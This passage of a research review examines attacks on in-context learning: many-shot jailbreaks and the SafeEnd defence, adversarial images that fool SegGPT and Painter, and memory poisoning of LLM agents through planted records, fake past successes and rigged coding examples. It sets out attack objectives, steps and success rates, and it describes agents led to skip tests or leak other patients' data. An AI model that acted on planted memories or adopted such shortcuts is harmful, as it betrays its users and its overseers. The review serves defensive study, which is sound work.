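
where $a$ sets the size of each step. Chen and colleagues propose that $N$ examples in the prompt affect the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as though its weights had briefly become

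$$\theta_{\text{prompt}} = \theta - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i,$$

where $\eta$ also sets a step size.

To look for such a shift, they recorded the activations at the last token of prompts that all ended in the same harmful request, and plotted them on a two-dimensional map made from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one harmful example before the request, the points for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fell in the harmful region, where the models refuse. The points moved steadily across the map with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and were in the harmless region with 16.

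The theory suggested a defence, SafeEnd. If harmful examples push the activations one way, an example of a refusal should push them back. SafeEnd adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's query. The table shows how often many-shot attacks produced an answer that a safety classifier judged unsafe, on a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | No defence | SafeEnd |
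|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper's table lists all these figures as results with 32 examples. But according to its text, Llama reached 63.5% with 64 examples, and Qwen reached 22.0% with 32 and 39.5% only with 256. The gains at 32 examples may be smaller than they appear in the table. The paper gives no rate without examples for GPT-4o and Gemini, so it is unclear how much of the 10% is due to the attack.

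SafeEnd's side effects were small. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. With SafeEnd, attack success rates stayed below about 4% in Llama, Qwen and two larger models as the number of harmful examples rose to 256. Chen and colleagues didn't test SafeEnd against attackers who know about it and adapt to it.

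### Does the fine-tuning theory explain the results?

The theory is supposed to explain why more examples have a stronger effect, but its formula for the prompt averages the examples' gradients. If every example has the same gradient $g$, fine-tuning on 16 examples moves the weights by $16ag$, sixteen times as far as fine-tuning on one. In the prompt formula, the shift is $\eta g$ whether there are 16 examples or one. The shift would grow with the number of examples if $\eta$ did, but Chen and colleagues give no reason why $\eta$ should grow.

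An average can still produce growth if the examples compete with something else in the prompt. Anil and colleagues describe a simple model of this kind. An attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, divides a fixed amount of attention among them. Suppose it gives one unit to each of $n$ examples and $w$ units to the marker at the start of the text. The examples then receive a share of

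$$\frac{n}{n + w}.$$

If $w$ is 16, one example gets 6% of the attention, 16 examples get 50% and 128 get 89%. Each new example adds less than the one before, and for large $n$ the gap to 100% shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, a power law. Diminishing returns also fit the hidden-task account in the previous section. Anil and colleagues didn't test whether their simple model accurately describes a real one.

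SafeEnd poses another problem for the theory. Chen and colleagues write the total shift at the query as the sum of a shift from the harmful examples and an opposing shift from the safety example. But in these language models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. SafeEnd's example comes after the query, so it can't change the activations there. It can affect only what follows, including the point where the model begins its answer.

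An average also doesn't depend on order, so the formula predicts that the safety example should work equally well anywhere in the context. In Chen and colleagues' test on Llama, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the safety example at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. They could reply that real fine-tuning also gives recent examples more influence. Another of their equations, which updates the weights token by token, does depend on order, but they use the averaged formula to explain the drift.

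They also have to explain how one refusal can cancel dozens of harmful examples. They propose that refusals produce a much larger gradient, but offer no measurement of it.

Recency is a simpler explanation for most of these results. Dai and Patel found that the examples nearest the query had the most influence, and SafeEnd puts a refusal immediately before the answer. Refusals at the start of the prompt have much less effect, even in larger numbers. When Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals before an attack with 205 examples, the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning before and after the attack reduced the rate to 2%. They didn't test the two halves of the warning separately, but the second half came last in the prompt, as SafeEnd's refusal does.

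The measured drift doesn't settle why more examples weaken refusals, because any process that makes a model more likely to comply should change its activations just before it answers. A better test would be to repeat the measurement with harmless examples, which made Llama less willing to comply with harmful requests in Dai and Patel's experiments. If harmless examples still moved its activations into the harmless region, the drift wouldn't be a reliable sign that refusals were weakening.

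### Copying from earlier answers

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked inside models for the parts that respond to bad examples. They gave 11 language models up to 40 demonstrations of text classification in which every label was consistently wrong, such as labeling all sports articles "business". Accuracy fell further as the number of demonstrations grew. On tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J increasingly chose the same wrong label as the demonstrations, so it was imitating them rather than making random errors.

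A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Halawi and colleagues read off its provisional answer after each one. In the early layers, demonstrations with correct and wrong labels led to similar answers. In GPT-J, the answers diverged after about layer 13, where the wrong labels began to make them less accurate. When they switched off everything after layer 16, accuracy with wrong labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, compared with 65.5% for the intact model with correct labels. The same change raised accuracy by less than a percentage point in the larger GPT-NeoX.

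Halawi and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads in the later layers. When the query is about a vegetable, such a head attends to the labels that followed earlier vegetables and makes those labels more likely. Using a small artificial task, they picked out five of these heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Across 14 other datasets, removing them closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between the model's performance with right and wrong demonstrations. Removing five random heads had almost no effect. When half of the labels were wrong, removing the chosen five closed only 15.1% of the gap.

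This account suggests why the number of examples matters. A longer list holds more answers to copy and is more likely to include one that closely matches the query. The copied answers also take up a larger share of the attention, as in Anil and colleagues' simple model. The account is also supported by an intervention. Halawi and colleagues removed the heads and the imitation weakened, whereas Chen and colleagues only observed a drift.

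However, these were classification tasks, where the model could copy a label from the prompt. In a many-shot jailbreak, the final request is new and its answer appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model would have to copy something more abstract, such as the practice of complying. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) offers some evidence that models can do this. It studies demonstrations of addition in which every answer is one too high. The models first work out the ordinary sum and then infer the extra step from the demonstrations, so they reproduce an operation, not just a word. The study also finds two further groups of heads that help process false demonstrations, which may be why removing five heads left most of the gap in place.

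A model can also copy a pattern from its examples and still refuse a request. Dai and Patel began every answer in their examples with the same neutral word. Llama used that word in 86.9% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never used it when refusing. Refusal seems to override the patterns Gemma picks up from the prompt, whereas Llama can follow them while refusing.

The two theories may be compatible, because copying heads could be the means by which a prompt has an effect like fine-tuning. Researchers could still narrow down the explanation by removing the copying heads from a model such as Llama-3.1-8B and measuring the many-shot curve again. If the curve became flat, copying would explain why the number of examples matters, though researchers would also need to check that ordinary in-context learning still worked.

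### When narrow examples have broad effects

Fine-tuning a model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe how some models trained this way praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* explains that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution.

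Narrow bad examples in a prompt can have a broad effect, as they can in fine-tuning, but only under certain conditions. Anil and colleagues found that examples from a single category of harm did not weaken refusals in another, whereas a varied set did. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in the context lead to broad misbehaviour when the prompt presents them as behaviour to continue, but not when it presents them as evidence to consult. This fits the idea that examples have this effect only when the model treats them as a pattern it should continue. The effect also depends on the model and on the content of the answers.

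The way examples are presented matters in fine-tuning too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the substance reduced misbehaviour by 52.5% on average. The fine-tuned model also behaved worse on test prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour.

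They found no such pattern when they used a prompt to give a model a bad persona, which suggests that prompting and fine-tuning work differently. But a persona prompt isn't a list of demonstrations, so this is only indirect evidence against Chen and colleagues' theory. Repeating the distance measurement with many-shot prompts would test the theory more directly.

Fine-tuning can also leave behind misbehaviour that depends on the prompt, even if nobody planted a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines methods meant to prevent emergent misalignment, such as adding a line to the training data that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable in that setting. The resulting models behaved well on standard questions, but when the questions included cues from the training data, they misbehaved in ways that the training had never shown them. A tester who doesn't know the cues can miss this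 misbehaviour, just as they can miss a backdoor if they don't know its trigger.

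## Can an altered image fool a vision model under a prompt the attacker cannot see?

Yes, but the damage depends on the model and on how far the hidden prompt differs from the one the attacker practised on. Hu and colleagues' attack changes only the query image. When they altered photographs of people, SegGPT failed to mark about 85% of the area it would otherwise have marked as people. They saw only the pictures the model returned. The attack did less damage to three other models, and it needs about 39,000 model calls per photograph.

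Unlike the maker of a task-specific backdoor, this attacker wants the damage to appear whatever the deployment prompt is.

### Why the prompt gets in the way

Some vision models make this easy. SAM, a segmentation model from Meta, turns a photograph into a list of numbers before it looks at the prompt, which is usually a point or a box drawn on the photograph. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, attacked that first stage. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers for photograph $x$, they looked for a small change $\delta$ that maximises

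$$\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

The prompt doesn't appear in this formula, so one altered photograph spoils the answer to every prompt. Changing each colour value by at most 1 level out of 255 lowered the overlap between SAM's predicted regions and the correct ones from 59.86% to 16.71%.

SegGPT has no comparable stage. It joins the query to the example pair and processes them together, so its computations on the query depend on the example. The example also sets the colours of the answer, so an attacker can't simply aim for a particular colour.

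Earlier work on models that answer questions about pictures shows that an attack computed for one prompt often fails on others. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) altered photographs to make OpenFlamingo answer "unknown" to everything. Across their test prompts, the attack succeeded 22% of the time when they used one prompt to compute the change and 62% of the time when they used ten. The rate rose to 74% when they also adjusted the ten prompts to resist the attack while computing the change. Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings in *Revisiting CroPA*. But both groups used the model's weights, which Hu and colleagues' attacker doesn't have.

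### Two goals that don't depend on the colours

Hu and colleagues chose goals that make sense in any set of colours. The first, which they call Color Hijack, is to fade objects into the background. The attacker takes the model's output for the unaltered photograph, finds the region $R$ where it drew objects, and then tries to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{3|R|}\sum_{u \in R} \lVert y_u - c_{\text{bg}} \rVert_2^2,$$

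where $y_u$ is the colour that the model now draws at pixel $u$ and $c_{\text{bg}}$ is the background colour. With colour values from 0 to 1, a pure red object on black scores 1/3, and an object that has vanished scores 0.

The second goal, Task Hijack, applies when the model gives each object its own colour so that software can count them. The attacker shifts all the colours towards their average. If one person is red and another of the same size is blue, both should turn purple, and the software should count one object instead of two.

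Without the weights, the attacker has to find the right change by trial. Hu and colleagues describe the change with a coarse grid of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, which they stretch over the photograph and apply only on and around the objects. Adjusting every colour value separately would mean 602,112 numbers. At each step they draw 32 random patterns $v_k$ of plus and minus ones, add a little of each pattern to the current grid $p$, subtract the same amount, and compare the two results:

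$$\hat g = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32} \frac{L(p+\mu v_k) - L(p-\mu v_k)}{2\mu}\, v_k$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the nudge, and $\hat g$ estimates the direction in which $L$ grows, so they move the grid in the opposite direction. Each step takes 64 calls for the 32 patterns and one more to check the new grid, so 600 steps take 39,000 calls.

### The photograph as its own demonstration

Each of those calls needs a demonstration, and the attacker doesn't have the real one. Hu and colleagues' main idea is to build a substitute from the photograph under attack. They first submit the clean photograph with any example of the same task and keep the output. The clean photograph and that output then serve as the demonstration in every later call, where the query is an altered copy of the photograph.

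To test the idea, Hu and colleagues ran each attack twice from the same starting example. One run used the photograph's own output as the stand-in, and the other kept using the starting example, an unrelated photograph with its correct output. Everything else was the same, including the number of calls. They attacked Painter and SegGPT on 200 photographs, each showing at least two people, and ConText and ConTextV on 50 images containing writing. *ConText* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the last two models, which mark or erase text in pictures. ConTextV was trained on more data. For each setting, Hu and colleagues then tested the altered images under ten demonstrations not used in the attack.

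The table shows how much of the marked area survived when the goal was to fade objects and no colour value changed by more than 16 levels out of 255:

| Model and task | Own output as stand-in | Random example as stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| SegGPT, separate people | 15.5% | 91.8% |
| SegGPT, categories | 36.4% | 79.2% |
| Painter, separate people | 46.0% | 62.7% |
| Painter, categories | 29.3% | 40.4% |
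| ConText, text | 52.2% | 78.4% |
| ConTextV, text | 61.3% | 83.3% |

The first row is by far the best case. Painter lost a good deal of the marked area even with a random stand-in, probably because its training used fixed colours and it relies less on the example pair. An attack on Painter is therefore less likely to fit the wrong example. SegGPT's training makes it rely on the example, which would explain why the choice of stand-in matters so much more for SegGPT.

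Hu and colleagues say the stand-in works because it matches the photograph. It may also work because the demonstration already contains the answer, which makes the model harder to fool. An alteration that fools the model even then should also fool it with a less helpful example, much as Luo and colleagues' resistant prompts made their attack carry over better. The results for ConText are at least compatible with this explanation. Its developers sometimes trained it with the query as its own demonstration, which made it better at using a correct answer in the prompt, so the stand-in may make it too hard for an attacker to fool.

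The damage was also uneven, which the averages don't show. In the main SegGPT test, which used one fixed starting example, an average of 14.8% of the area marked as separate people survived, but the median was 0.2%. At least half of the photographs lost almost all of that area, and the other half must have kept nearly 30% on average.

Three simpler attacks failed on SegGPT, each leaving at least 98.7% of the marked area in place. One added random noise, one pushed the output away from the original in any direction, and one tried to reproduce the exact output of a successful attack. The last failure is puzzling when the goal is fading, because most of the objects in a successful output have taken the background colour, so copying that output should be almost the same task as fading them.

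### Merging objects worked less well

To measure merging, Hu and colleagues take the most common colour among the attacked objects and compute how far the object pixels are from it on average, ignoring very small differences. A score of zero means everything has become one colour. On SegGPT, clean photographs scored 0.344. Using a random example as the stand-in left the score almost unchanged at 0.345, while using the photograph's own output lowered it by only about a third, to 0.225. On Painter, the score fell from 0.315 for clean photographs to 0.244.

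Partial merging can still ruin an object count made by software. With the fixed starting example, the software found about a third fewer people in SegGPT's attacked outputs and merged 39.7% of the pairs. Only 23.7% of the original outlines still had a reasonable match. In Painter's outputs, the software merged 20.5% of the pairs, but only 5.8% of the outlines still had a match, so the attack distorted the shapes more than it joined them.

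### How different were the unseen prompts?

The ten test demonstrations were new to the attacker, but they came from the same collection of images and set the same task. Hu and colleagues also tried larger changes on SegGPT. The table again shows the share of the marked area that survived fading:

| Deployment prompt | Separate people | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Same task and colour scheme | 14.8% | 29.3% |
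| Different colours | 35.5% | 32.2% |
| Three demonstrations instead of one | 10.8% | 33.3% |
| The other of the two tasks | 53.3% | 53.2% |

Extra demonstrations gave little or no protection, as in Abad and colleagues' backdoor tests, where no choice of example pair helped. Changing the task helped much more, but the change was modest because both tasks colour in the people in a photograph. Painter can also estimate depth or remove rain, and the experiments don't show whether an image altered to defeat segmentation would also disrupt those tasks.

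Merging was more sensitive to colour. With a different palette, the attack lowered the colour distance by 0.076, less than half the 0.163 with the original. The two measures gave conflicting results with three demonstrations. The attack lowered the colour distance by only 0.054, but it concentrated the attacked pixels in a few colours more strongly than it had with one demonstration.

### Damage to a model trained on the labels

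People use models like SegGPT to label pictures for training other models. With Autodistill, a public tool, a user can label a few images and have SegGPT label the rest of a folder. Hu and colleagues used it to label 120 images, then trained a YOLO object detector on the results. When all the images were clean, the detector scored 0.761 on mAP50, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 in which a detection is correct if it overlaps the real object by at least half. When 30% of the images had been altered to make objects fade, the score fell to 0.281.

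The 36 bad images therefore lowered the detector's score by 63%. A missing label does more harm than a missing picture because it trains the detector to treat a visible person as background. But the test scored the detector on only 30 images and did not compare it with one trained on the 84 clean images alone. If that detector scored well, a labelling service could recover most of the loss by discarding any photograph in which SegGPT found suspiciously little.

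### Is the attack practical?

At one call per second, 39,000 calls take almost 11 hours. Altering 36 images at that rate would take 1.4 million calls. Stopping early makes the attack cheaper but weaker:

| Calls per image | Area surviving, separate people | Colour distance after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 65.1% | 0.257 |
| 13,000 | 50.8% | 0.210 |
| 26,000 | 26.5% | 0.184 |
| 39,000 | 14.8% | 0.179 |

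A service could also notice thousands of nearly identical pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, looked for such runs of queries to image classifiers and detected up to 100% of the attacks, with false alarms on at most 6% of innocent sequences. They kept false alarms low by checking how the classifier's probabilities changed from one query to the next. That check would not apply directly to SegGPT, which returns a picture instead of class probabilities. A service that relied on similarity alone might flag ordinary surveillance video, whose successive frames look alike.

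However, SegGPT is free to download, so an attacker can run a copy unobserved and use its weights instead of working by trial and error. The restriction to returned pictures matters most for private models, for which there is little evidence. Roboflow's *Auto Label*, a commercial labelling service, uses general models such as Google's Gemini 4, which Hu and colleagues didn't test. Their attacker must also be able to submit demonstrations to the target system, which a service with a fixed, hidden prompt may not allow.

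Attacks are much more effective when the attacker has access to the model's weights. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked SAM3, a successor to SAM that also accepts a written description of the object. They computed a single pattern that could be added to any video frame, with changes of at most 10 levels out of 255. On one set of videos, the pattern cut the overlap with the correct regions from 68.48% to zero under written prompts. On another, it cut the overlap from 85.29% to 6.29% when the user marked a point. Even with the weights, the attack was less effective when the user drew a box, cutting the overlap from 88.28% to 39.62%.

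Changing the model can also weaken an attack. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier method reduced performance by 98.25% on the original SAM but by only 22.26% on its successor, SAM2. They attribute the difference partly to SAM2's use of the prompt and of earlier video frames, and designed a stronger attack to overcome both.

The alterations in Hu and colleagues' main results may be visible too. They can be as large as 16 levels out of 255, about 6% of the full range, while Croce and Hein consider changes of up to 4 levels invisible in most cases. Hu and colleagues also tried limits of 8 and 32. For merging on SegGPT, the colour distance was 0.218 at 8 levels, 0.181 at 16 and 0.176 at 32, so an attacker gains little by raising the limit from 16 to 32.

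### Possible defences

Hu and colleagues suggest training models to resist altered images, comparing outputs under trusted prompts, and checking automatically for odd colours or object counts. They tested none of these. Comparing outputs from several prompts for the same task may not help much, because the attack would spoil them all in the same way. Prompts for different tasks look more promising, since about half of the marked area survived when the task changed.

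Another option is to change the picture before the model sees it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik (2026) applied random transformations to altered pictures and raised the models' performance from near zero to about the level of models trained to resist such attacks. But distortion didn't help when Zhou and colleagues added spatter or changed the colour saturation in the SAM3 videos. Overlap on attacked frames stayed below 15%, while overlap on clean frames fell from about 70% to 40%. Neither experiment tested a model that learns its task from image pairs. An attacker who expected random transformations could also include them in the 39,000 trial calls.

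## Who can write into a deployed model's context?

ICLAttack and BadChain assume that the attacker can edit the prompt. In a working product, an ordinary user of a shared agent, the author of a web page and the maker of a coding tool can each add text to someone else's prompt. In experiments, agents have saved planted examples and imitated them in later tasks, but success rates vary widely. One attack misled GPT-4o-mini in 62% of tests when the agent's memory was empty, but in less than 7% when the memory already held six correct records.

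### Five routes into the prompt

Ren and colleagues name shared prompt templates and agent systems as places where users may not fully control the demonstrations. The main routes differ in who controls the text, how long it stays and whom it reaches:

| Route | Who controls the text | How long a planted item lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt template | The template's author | Until the author or the user changes the template | Everyone who uses the template |
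| Tool that supplies examples to a coding assistant | The tool's maker | As long as the user keeps the tool | All its users, or only those whose code contains a chosen word |
| Documents fetched by search | Anyone who can edit or add a page | Until someone corrects or removes the page | Everyone whose query retrieves it |
| An agent's saved memory | The agent, which saves what it has read or done | Until someone deletes the record | One user, or all users of a shared memory |
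| Tool output, such as an email | The sender or author | One session, unless the agent saves it | The user whose agent reads it |

A malicious email normally affects a single session, but an agent with long-term memory may save the email's contents and use them later. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested this on five personal assistant designs in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. Their attacker could only send messages and had no access to the user's account or the agent's memory. The assistants saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

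### Obeying an instruction and copying an example

Torres and colleagues describe an attacker who plants instructions and false facts, such as a fake new email address for a colleague. A planted example instead shows the model a task and a result, and the attack succeeds if the model infers a harmful pattern and applies it to a new task. To make a coding agent skip its tests, an attacker could plant an instruction to skip them or an example, such as a record of an earlier job in which the agent skipped them and everything went well. Researchers often call both methods "memory poisoning", but a defence against one may not stop the other.

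### The agent has to find the example

An agent may have thousands of saved records, far more than it can usefully put in a prompt. For each new query, it retrieves the few most similar records and uses them as demonstrations. A separate model, the embedder, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the agent picks the records whose numbers are closest to the query's. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) therefore divides these attacks into two stages, retrieving the poisoned record and imitating it. If the attacker can't write to the memory directly, the agent also has to save the record, so

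$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{imitated} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

With chances of 90%, 50% and 40%, for example, the attack succeeds 18% of the time.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, concentrated on retrieval. Their attacker can add a few records to the memory, has white-box access to the embedder and needs a trigger in the user's query. The triggers in earlier sections acted on the model's answer, but this one acts mainly on the search. If $E$ is the embedder and $q \oplus t$ is query $q$ with trigger $t$, the attacker looks for a trigger that minimises

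$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q \in Q}\lVert E(q \oplus t) - c_n\rVert \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\lVert E(q \oplus t) - \bar{E}(t)\rVert.$$

Here $Q$ is a set of sample queries, $c_1$ to $c_N$ are the centres of groups of ordinary records, and $\bar{E}(t)$ is the average position of the queries with the trigger. The first term pushes those queries away from the ordinary records, and the second pulls them close together. The poisoned records contain the same trigger, so they lie in the same region, and a search tends to find them when the query has the trigger but seldom otherwise.

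Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a hospital-records agent. They added 20 poisoned records to the roughly 23,000 in the driving agent's memory, 4 to the question-answering agent's 10,000 and 2 to the hospital-records agent's roughly 700. On average, 81.2% of the searches returned only poisoned records, and 62.6% of the tests ended in the harm the attacker wanted. The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure but not the rate of harm.

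Even the 62.6% may be too high. In one experiment with Llama 3, the hospital agent took the attacker's action in only 7.7% of the cases where it had retrieved the poison, yet the paper counts harm in 68.9% of tests. Without an attack, the same agent got 67.2% of its queries wrong. The paper reports no rate of harm for untampered agents, so ordinary mistakes may explain much of the 68.9%. The evidence is better for the hospital agent running on GPT-3.5, which took the attacker's action more than 90% of the time after retrieving the poison.

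### An ordinary user as the attacker

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe MINJA, an attack that requires only a user account. They assume that all users of an agent share one memory and that the attacker can't tamper with other users' queries. In their hospital example, the attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data.

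The attacker begins by asking ordinary questions about the first patient and adding a false claim that the records have moved. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and saves the exchange. In later questions the attacker shortens the claim and finally drops it, while the agent keeps copying the false step from its saved exchanges. The memory then contains normal-looking questions answered with false reasoning. When someone else asks about that patient, the agent retrieves these exchanges as demonstrations and repeats the false step.

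Dong and colleagues tested this on hospital, shopping and question-answering agents built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries and, later, for 76.8% of the victims' queries. On one hospital database, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on a second hospital database and on the shopping site.

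Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the hospital attack on two small models:

| Model | Success with an empty memory | Success with six correct records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% |

Llama still accepted nearly all of the attacker's false claims but did not act on them later. Sunil and colleagues suggest that it followed the correct records instead. This explanation fits the idea behind ICLShield that clean and poisoned demonstrations compete.

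Differences in design probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Dong and colleagues sent 15 attack queries for each victim, and none of their ordinary queries concerned that victim. Sunil and colleagues sent only two, and two of their six correct records concerned the same patient, so those records competed directly with the poisoned ones. Their agent also measured similarity by counting the character changes needed to turn one text into another, which favoured records that didn't mention a second patient. The test was also small, with only one pair of patients. The paper describes 50 versions of the attack, but its 6.67% rate is 1 in 15, which is impossible with 50 trials.

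### Fake successes

Some agents save records of their successful tasks so they can repeat what worked. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) hid fake records of success in a project's documentation. A data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o read the documentation and saved the fake records alongside genuine ones. The fake records described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks, as proven methods. The agent retrieved them whenever a new task looked similar, so the attack needed no trigger. They stayed until someone purged the memory, and in a shared memory they could reach every user.

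This attack depends on the agent running code it finds in the documentation, which writes the fake records. An attacker who can get an agent to run code could often do more immediate damage, but the fake records keep working after the file is gone.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested fake successes without that assumption on two current agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Both ran on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers put the planted text in material such as web pages, emails and files, checked whether the agent saved it, and then asked a related question in a new session. The rates for acting on an item cover only the items that the agent had saved:

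| Planted item | OpenClaw saved it | OpenClaw acted on it | Hermes saved it | Hermes acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Fake past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |

Both agents saved fake successes more often than commands but acted on them less often. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attack works from start to finish. For OpenClaw, this is 8.1% for commands and 3.7% for fake successes. For Hermes, it is 36.8% and 26.0%. Fake successes were therefore the weaker attack overall, though not by much on Hermes.

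Hermes is more vulnerable partly because it loads its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves saved memory only when it runs a search. Hermes also saves more of what it reads.

### Examples from a coding tool

An attacker who controls the tool that chooses the demonstrations doesn't have to wait for anyone to retrieve them. In *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer who installs a tool that finds helpful examples for a coding model. The tool normally works as promised, but when the code contains a word the attacker chose, it renames variables in the examples. The example code still does the same thing and the answers stay correct, but the new names push the model towards a mistake.

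The tool finds these names separately for each user query, by trying replacements and keeping those that move the model's answer in the wrong direction. It also uses the model's internal representations to choose names that look natural. With five altered examples, StarChat, an open model with 16 billion weights, fell from 60.3% accuracy to 14.6% at spotting defects in C code. Guessing would give about 50%, so the tool was steering the model toward wrong answers. It needed an average of 114 model calls for each answer it changed.

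The attack was much weaker on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tailoring examples to these models would have been expensive, so Ge and colleagues reused examples they had prepared on CodeLlama, another open model, and asked for written summaries of code. In one of eight tests, GPT-4's summaries of Java code lost 24.2% of their quality score. The loss was 13% or less in the other seven. These models are now old, and the results don't show how a current coding assistant would respond.

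### Why a filter for commands can miss an example

Many defences against planted text look for commands, such as an order to ignore the user or to remember something. Ge and colleagues' examples contain no commands, only valid code with correct answers.

The harmful pattern in ICLAttack's demonstrations exists only across the set, so a filter that checks one example at a time can't detect it, however well it analyzes each one. To detect the pattern, a filter would have to compare the examples and look for features that predict the label suspiciously well.

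Dash and colleagues measured the weakness by testing four filters designed to catch planted commands. The best, PromptArmor, uses a language model with 70 billion weights. It caught 84.4% of the attacks with obvious signs, such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 42.5% of those without, which included false facts and fake successes. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Retraining a smaller filter, PIGuard, on poisoned memories raised its detection of attacks without obvious signs from 18.3% to 46.7%, but its false alarms rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

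Filters for odd wording were no more effective against Ge and colleagues' altered code. Deleting out-of-place words cut the attack's success rate from 21.6% to 11.8% when the prompt contained one example, but only from 50.0% to 49.1% when it contained five.

Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check users' queries for the MINJA attack. Told to flag anything that might be risky, it caught 123 of 135 attack queries on one hospital database but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. Given a more specific description of the attack, it caught 131 of the 135 on that database but none of the 135 attack queries on a shopping site.

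### How long a planted item stays active

The best evidence on how long an attack's effects last comes from planted instructions. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one malicious instruction to a single tool output and followed its effects through later sessions, using GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. When they tuned the instruction to each system, it affected 9.3% to 46.3% of later tasks of the same kind. In longer runs of up to 60 sessions with mixed tasks, the effect faded in four systems, but in the fifth, Letta, it still appeared in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

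The instruction had much less effect when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. It then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and none in Letta. This agrees with Sunil and colleagues' finding that a few correct records can defeat an attack that works on an empty memory. But even a low rate per task adds up over time. In Memora, the instruction affected 5.3% of later tasks but had an effect at least once in 45.2% of runs.

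Planted text can also multiply, because an agent that acts on it and saves an account of what it did adds a new record with the same content to the memory. In A-MEM, another of the five systems, 63% of the retrievals that contained the tuned instruction included at least one such copy. Planted examples could spread in the same way, and the copies would be harder to recognise because an agent that imitates a fake success and finishes the job has a real success to save. Dash and colleagues warn of this in Hermes, which turns finished jobs into reusable procedures and treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed.

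### Incidents outside experiments

Dash and colleagues mention incidents of memory poisoning involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Yang and colleagues cite reports from Microsoft and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Socket, published between October 2025 and May 2026, as evidence that memory can turn one exposure into lasting behaviour. Both groups cite these cases only briefly, and neither identifies any as an attack with planted examples. The cases are reason to take memory poisoning seriously, but they don't establish that anyone has used a fake success or a misleading set of correct examples against a real product.

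### Controlling what gets in

Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, so that an agent can give less weight to a web page than to its user, but they did not test this. A record that the agent wrote after imitating a planted example would appear to come from the agent itself, so the system would also have to record which earlier memories the agent had used for that job.

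A related idea is to give whoever writes to the memory a trust score. In simulations, *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) gave well-behaved agents a score of 0.945 out of 1. When an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began adding contradictory content, its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. The scores can therefore separate good writers from bad ones, but these figures don't measure how many attacks they would stop. A correctly labelled example contradicts nothing, so it might not lower the score.

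*Ground Truth First* (2026) found that a memory system that distrusts everything from third parties also suppresses legitimate information. For example, an assistant that ignores every claim in an email is hard to poison, but it can't tell its user about a meeting change announced by email.

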